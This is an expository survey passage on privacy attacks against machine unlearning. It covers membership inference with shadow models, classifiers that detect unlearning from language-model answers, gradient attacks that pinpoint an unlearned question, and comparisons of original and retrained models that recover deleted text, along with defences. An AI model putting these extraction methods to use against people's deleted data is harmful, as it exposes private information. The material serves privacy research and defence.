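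Hayes and colleagues describe membership inference after unlearning as a game. A developer trains a model, unlearns a forget set, and tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a forgotten example or one the model never trained on. The attacker then has to say which kind it is.

Most unlearning studies use an attack that applies one rule to every example, which can miss large differences. Suppose models that never saw either of two cat pictures give the correct label average log-odds of 4 for the ordinary picture and −1 for the unusual one. After unlearning, the averages are 3 and 0. The mean across the two pictures is 1.5 in both cases, so a test that compares group averages finds no difference. An attacker who knows the average for each picture from models that never saw it can look for a lower value on the first and a higher value on the second. If the values for each picture have a standard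 deviation of 0.5, this attacker judges each picture correctly 84% of the time.

Hayes and colleagues' U-LiRA works out a separate rule for each example. The attacker trains many *shadow models*, which imitate the model under attack. Some of them train on the example and then unlearn it, while others never train on it. The attacker records the log-odds that each shadow model gives the correct label and fits a normal distribution to each group. With $o$ for the value from the model under attack, the estimated probability that it has unlearned the example is

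$$\frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_F,\sigma_F^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_F,\sigma_F^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_R,\sigma_R^2)}$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the normal density, $\mu_F$ and $\sigma_F$ describe the models that unlearned the example, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ describe those that never trained on it. For the cat picture, a value of 3.2 gives a probability of 77%.

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning method on 40 forget sets per model, each with 200 pictures from one class. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best single-rule attack were each right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB, or with a method that pushes most weights toward zero, the single-rule attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the single-rule attack's, so a single-rule result of 54% would correspond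 to roughly 58% to 62% for U-LiRA. The average leak was modest, but the risk varied widely between pictures, and for some it was higher after unlearning than before.

The leak was much larger in a language model. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 300 invented examples, split into random strings, private facts about made-up people, and false answers. They then unlearned one group, using either gradient ascent or further training on the retain set. U-LiRA's accuracy stayed above 80% for the private facts and the false answers.

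U-LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the training procedure and has similar data. Hayes and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in most settings, but argue that a privacy test should assume the strongest attacker. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, think that even U-LiRA understates the risk, because its forget sets are random examples, most of which are fairly safe. Their attack, RULI, targets vulnerable examples and also needs only the final model. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it identified at least 20% of the CIFAR images that a method based on gradient ascent had unlearned, and up to 54% of short text sequences. If half the examples tested were forgotten ones, an attacker with the 20% result would classify only about 60% of all the examples correctly, but about 95% of those flagged as forgotten would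 be.

### Too little forgetting and too much

In the PaLM 2 experiment, the random strings were hardest to detect after two epochs of unlearning. By the tenth epoch, the attack was as accurate as it had been before unlearning. At first the model still gave the strings too much probability, and later it gave them far too little. Either error reveals the deletion, because the attacker's shadow models go through the same unlearning and make the same error.

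Stopping at a different time for each string did not solve this. Hayes and colleagues stopped unlearning each string once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. Many strings kept losing probability anyway, probably because unlearning the others taught the model to assign low probability to any random string. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. A matching loss would push a string's probability back up if it fell below that average, so it should do better against U-LiRA, but this experiment did not test one.

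Matching a reference too exactly can also give the unlearned model away. Suppose a developer averages the outputs of ten retrained models and the student reproduces the average perfectly. The average varies only about a third as much as one retrained model's output, so the student's outputs fall too close to the mean. If the outputs are normally distributed, an attacker who knows the method can identify forgotten examples with about 75% accuracy, even though the student's outputs have the correct mean. Matching a single retrained model avoids this problem.

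When the forget set is a whole class, an unlearned model's wrong answers can distinguish it from a retrained one. An image classifier retrained without automobiles tends to label them as trucks. Many unlearning methods lower the probability of "automobile" without moving that probability to the classes a retrained model would choose. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (2026) introduces an attack that checks the model's predictions for related classes, and the attack detected leaks from many leading methods. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) describes the same attack, which worked well with only one retrained model.

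*Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* also proposes a remedy called TREW, which moves the forgotten class's probability to similar classes, much as retraining would. TREW leaked less on several image datasets, which is direct evidence that imitating a retrained model's outputs more closely can make a deletion harder to detect.

### Traces in answers to unrelated questions

Someone with no candidate examples can still try to detect whether a model has unlearned anything. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to do this from a language model's responses. The classifiers were over 90% accurate even on responses to questions unrelated to the forgotten content.

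Chen and colleagues tested Zephyr 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Yi 34B, according to Papernotes, a site that summarises research papers. They used either RMU or NPO to make each model unlearn the hazardous topics in WMDP. They then collected answers from the original and unlearned versions, converted each one into a vector, and trained a small two-layer network to predict which version produced it. They also trained networks on the models' internal activations just before the logits.

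The table shows how often the classifier was right about text from models unlearned with RMU. UltraChat is a collection of ordinary conversations.

| Model | Classifier's training questions | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95% | 52% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP and MMLU | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| Yi 34B | WMDP and MMLU | 94% | 96% | 87% |

A classifier trained only on questions about the forgotten topics did little better than chance on unrelated questions. Mixed training helped, and UltraChat is the better test of this because none of the classifiers trained on its questions. Even 68% accuracy could be enough for an observer who collects many answers. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 25 answers would be right about 97% of the time.

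Detection also depended heavily on the unlearning method. With text from Zephyr, the classifier detected NPO 99% to 100% of the time in every setting, probably because NPO had made the model's answers worse in general. For RMU, the classifier's accuracy on Zephyr's answers to MMLU questions was only 54%. Access to the activations raised accuracy on unrelated questions above 90% for most models.

Chen and colleagues looked for the traces along the direction in which a model's activations varied most. After NPO, the final layer's activations had shifted along this direction, even on unrelated questions. After RMU, the clearest shifts were in earlier layers, where it had changed the weights. The final layer's activations before and after RMU did not differ along that direction, but a nonlinear method could still separate them.

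These classifiers compare an unlearned model with the original model. A retrained model would also write somewhat differently from the original, so a classifier might flag it too. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how easily someone could distinguish an unlearned model from one that never saw the data. To train the classifier, an observer would need labelled answers from both the original and unlearned versions of some model. Classifiers often worked on models other than the one they were trained on, but those trained on Llama transferred poorly.

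The study tested only RMU and NPO, neither of which trains a model to match a reference, so any conclusion about reference matching is an inference. Matching on the forget set alone could well leave traces in unrelated answers too.

### An observer with the weights

Matched models relearned Korean faster than retrained ones, so someone with the weights could use relearning speed to detect a deletion. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) tried the harder task of finding the exact question a model had unlearned, using a test they call Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks (FUMA). The design and figures below are from a version of the paper on Stanford's website.

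In most of their tests, Deepak and colleagues made Llama 2 7B unlearn a single question and its answer. The question was about either an invented author from TOFU or a real public figure the model had learned about in pretraining. The attacker gets the unlearned model and five questions without answers, and has to pick the question that was unlearned. In the harder version, all five are about the same person. Their experiments produced 258 unlearned models, and the table shows how often each attack ranked the unlearned question first, averaged over 101 of them.

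| Attack | Access | Mixed topics | Same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | None | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | Outputs | 23% | 23% |
| Lowest loss over several sampled answers | Output probabilities | 23% | 21% |
| Size of the gradient | Weights | 41% | 35% |
| Gradient in the adapters relative to other layers | Weights | 99% | 99% |

The attacks without access to the weights did little better than guessing. The gradient attacks measure how strongly the weights would change if the model trained on each question. Deepak and colleagues suggest that unlearning raises the loss sharply around the target question but barely changes it for similar questions, which makes the gradient unusually large at the target. The best attack was still right 98% of the time with 1,000 candidates. When given only a list of topics with 2,878 questions in total, it found the exact question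 in 27 of 30 models.

The 99% result depends on unlearning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters. The attacker knows which weights are adapters and can compare their gradients with those of the other weights. Using only gradients from the other layers, the attacker picked the right question 33% of the time. Merging the adapters into the original weights would remove the visible distinction, but anyone with the original weights could subtract them and recover the change.

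Deepak and colleagues found that the size of the adapters made little difference, and took this to suggest that the attack would also work after full fine-tuning. They did not test that, and the weak result without adapters is a reason for caution. They also trained for 600 epochs on each question, because shorter training left the answer intact. The main experiments used gradient ascent with a retain loss, so the 99% does not directly apply to a model trained to match a reference.

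In the same study, comparing with the original model helped the attacker even without gradients. Accuracy was 20% using only the unlearned model's loss on each question, and 49% using the difference between that loss and the original model's.

### An observer who kept the original model

In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, later published as *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied what an attacker can recover with access to both the original and the unlearned model, even if the second model really was retrained. The attacker has both models' output probabilities, which is possible if the developer published the original weights or the attacker saved the original model's outputs before the deletion. The attacker also knows the beginning of each removed text, such as a patient's name and date of birth, and tries to recover the rest.

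The attack works because deletion changes some predictions more than others. Suppose a deleted medical note mentions a clinic in Lyon. Where the city's name appears, the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 40% and "Lyon" 30%, so its top prediction is wrong. The retrained model gives "Paris" 42% and "Lyon" 5%. Only "Lyon" has lost most of its probability, which suggests that it was in the note. The attack recovers deleted content from the same kind of difference between two models that Divergence Decoding uses to suppress it.

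Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models on each dataset, then fine-tuned them again from the same starting point without a tenth of the data. The table shows the share of removed texts whose continuation the attacker recovered exactly. The texts from the WMDP benchmark were ordinary biology papers.

| Dataset | Language model | Retrained model alone | Original model alone | Both models |
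|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The retrained model reveals almost nothing by itself. Its release still helps an attacker who has the original model, and in two cases it more than doubled the number of exact recoveries. But with Llama 2 on MUSE, an attacker could already get most of the recovered text from the original model. The gain shrank as the original model memorised more of the data, because there was less left to recover. On synthetic medical records, exact recovery rose from 14% with the original model alone to 21% with both.

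The comparison also exposes people who did not ask for deletion. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, trained a classifier to sort examples into forgotten, retained and never seen, using the probability the model gave the correct label before and after removal. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines how many members of each group it finds with how often its assignments to that group are right. Random guessing among three equal groups would score about 33%. The table shows the results for Pythia 70M, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text, on sentences labelled by sentiment and on news posts.

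| Unlearning method | Sentences | News posts |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 74% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain loss | 69% | 59% |
| NPO with a retain loss | 71% | 66% |

Retraining gave no more protection than the approximate methods. In practice the attack would be less accurate at finding forgotten examples, because they are usually a tiny minority. Fu and colleagues found that the attack's performance fell noticeably when the three groups were unequal in size.

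*Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the comparison reveals retained examples. A classifier has memorised its retained pictures, so its confidence in them hardly changes after a deletion. Its confidence in unseen pictures depends more on what it learned from the training set as a whole, so it tends to shift more. Stable confidence is therefore evidence that a picture is still in the training data.

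A better reference model cannot prevent this leak. The attack uses only the outputs of the original model and of the model that replaced it. If the unlearned model gives exactly the same outputs as a retrained one, the attacker can recover just as much as after retraining. To limit the leak, the developer can only keep the original model's outputs from the attacker or obscure the change between the two models.

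### Withholding the original model or hiding the change

*Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that attackers can rarely obtain both the original model and the unlearned one, because the second usually overwrites the first. This is a fair point about a model on a company's own servers, if nobody saved its earlier outputs, but it doesn't apply to published weights, which a developer cannot recall. Xue and colleagues add that a person who asks for deletion has a good reason to query the model before and after, to check that the developer complied, and could use the same access to investigate other people's data.

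Wu and colleagues tested two ways to hide the change. The first was to add unrelated text when retraining Phi-1.5, so that the difference between the models would reflect more than the deletion. Adding ten times as much unrelated text as the forget set contained reduced recovery only slightly, so combining a deletion with a routine update may not conceal much. The second was to add random noise to each training step of the retrained model. With enough noise, an attacker with both models recovered little more than one with only the original, but the retrained model was barely better on the retain set than the pretrained model it started from.

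Fu and colleagues tested three defences with retraining as the unlearning method. The first gives users the predicted label but no probabilities. The second is heavy *dropout*, which switches off random units during training to reduce memorisation. The third is differentially private training, which adds noise. The table gives the attack's F1 score and the model's accuracy on unseen test data.

| Defence | Attack on image classifier | Image classifier accuracy | Attack on Pythia 70M | Pythia 70M accuracy |
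|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 68% | 74% | 46% |
| Labels only | 53% | 68% | 66% | 46% |
| Dropout | 44% | 63% | 50% | 42% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 35% | 50% | 34% | 31% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 34% | 47% | 29% | 28% |

The image classifier is a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Differential privacy reduced the attack's success to roughly the level of guessing, but lowered accuracy by 15 to 21 percentage points. Fu and colleagues consider dropout the best compromise, since it removed much of the leak and lowered accuracy by only about 4 or 5 points. Withholding the probabilities doesn't lower accuracy, but it gives the least protection and isn't suitable for every application.

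This experiment used differential privacy to train both the original and the retrained model, so a developer would have to adopt it before anyone asked for deletion. Once the original model is public, the developer can add noise only to its replacement, as Wu and colleagues did. Adding noise to hide the change also makes the replacement a worse match for the retrained model.
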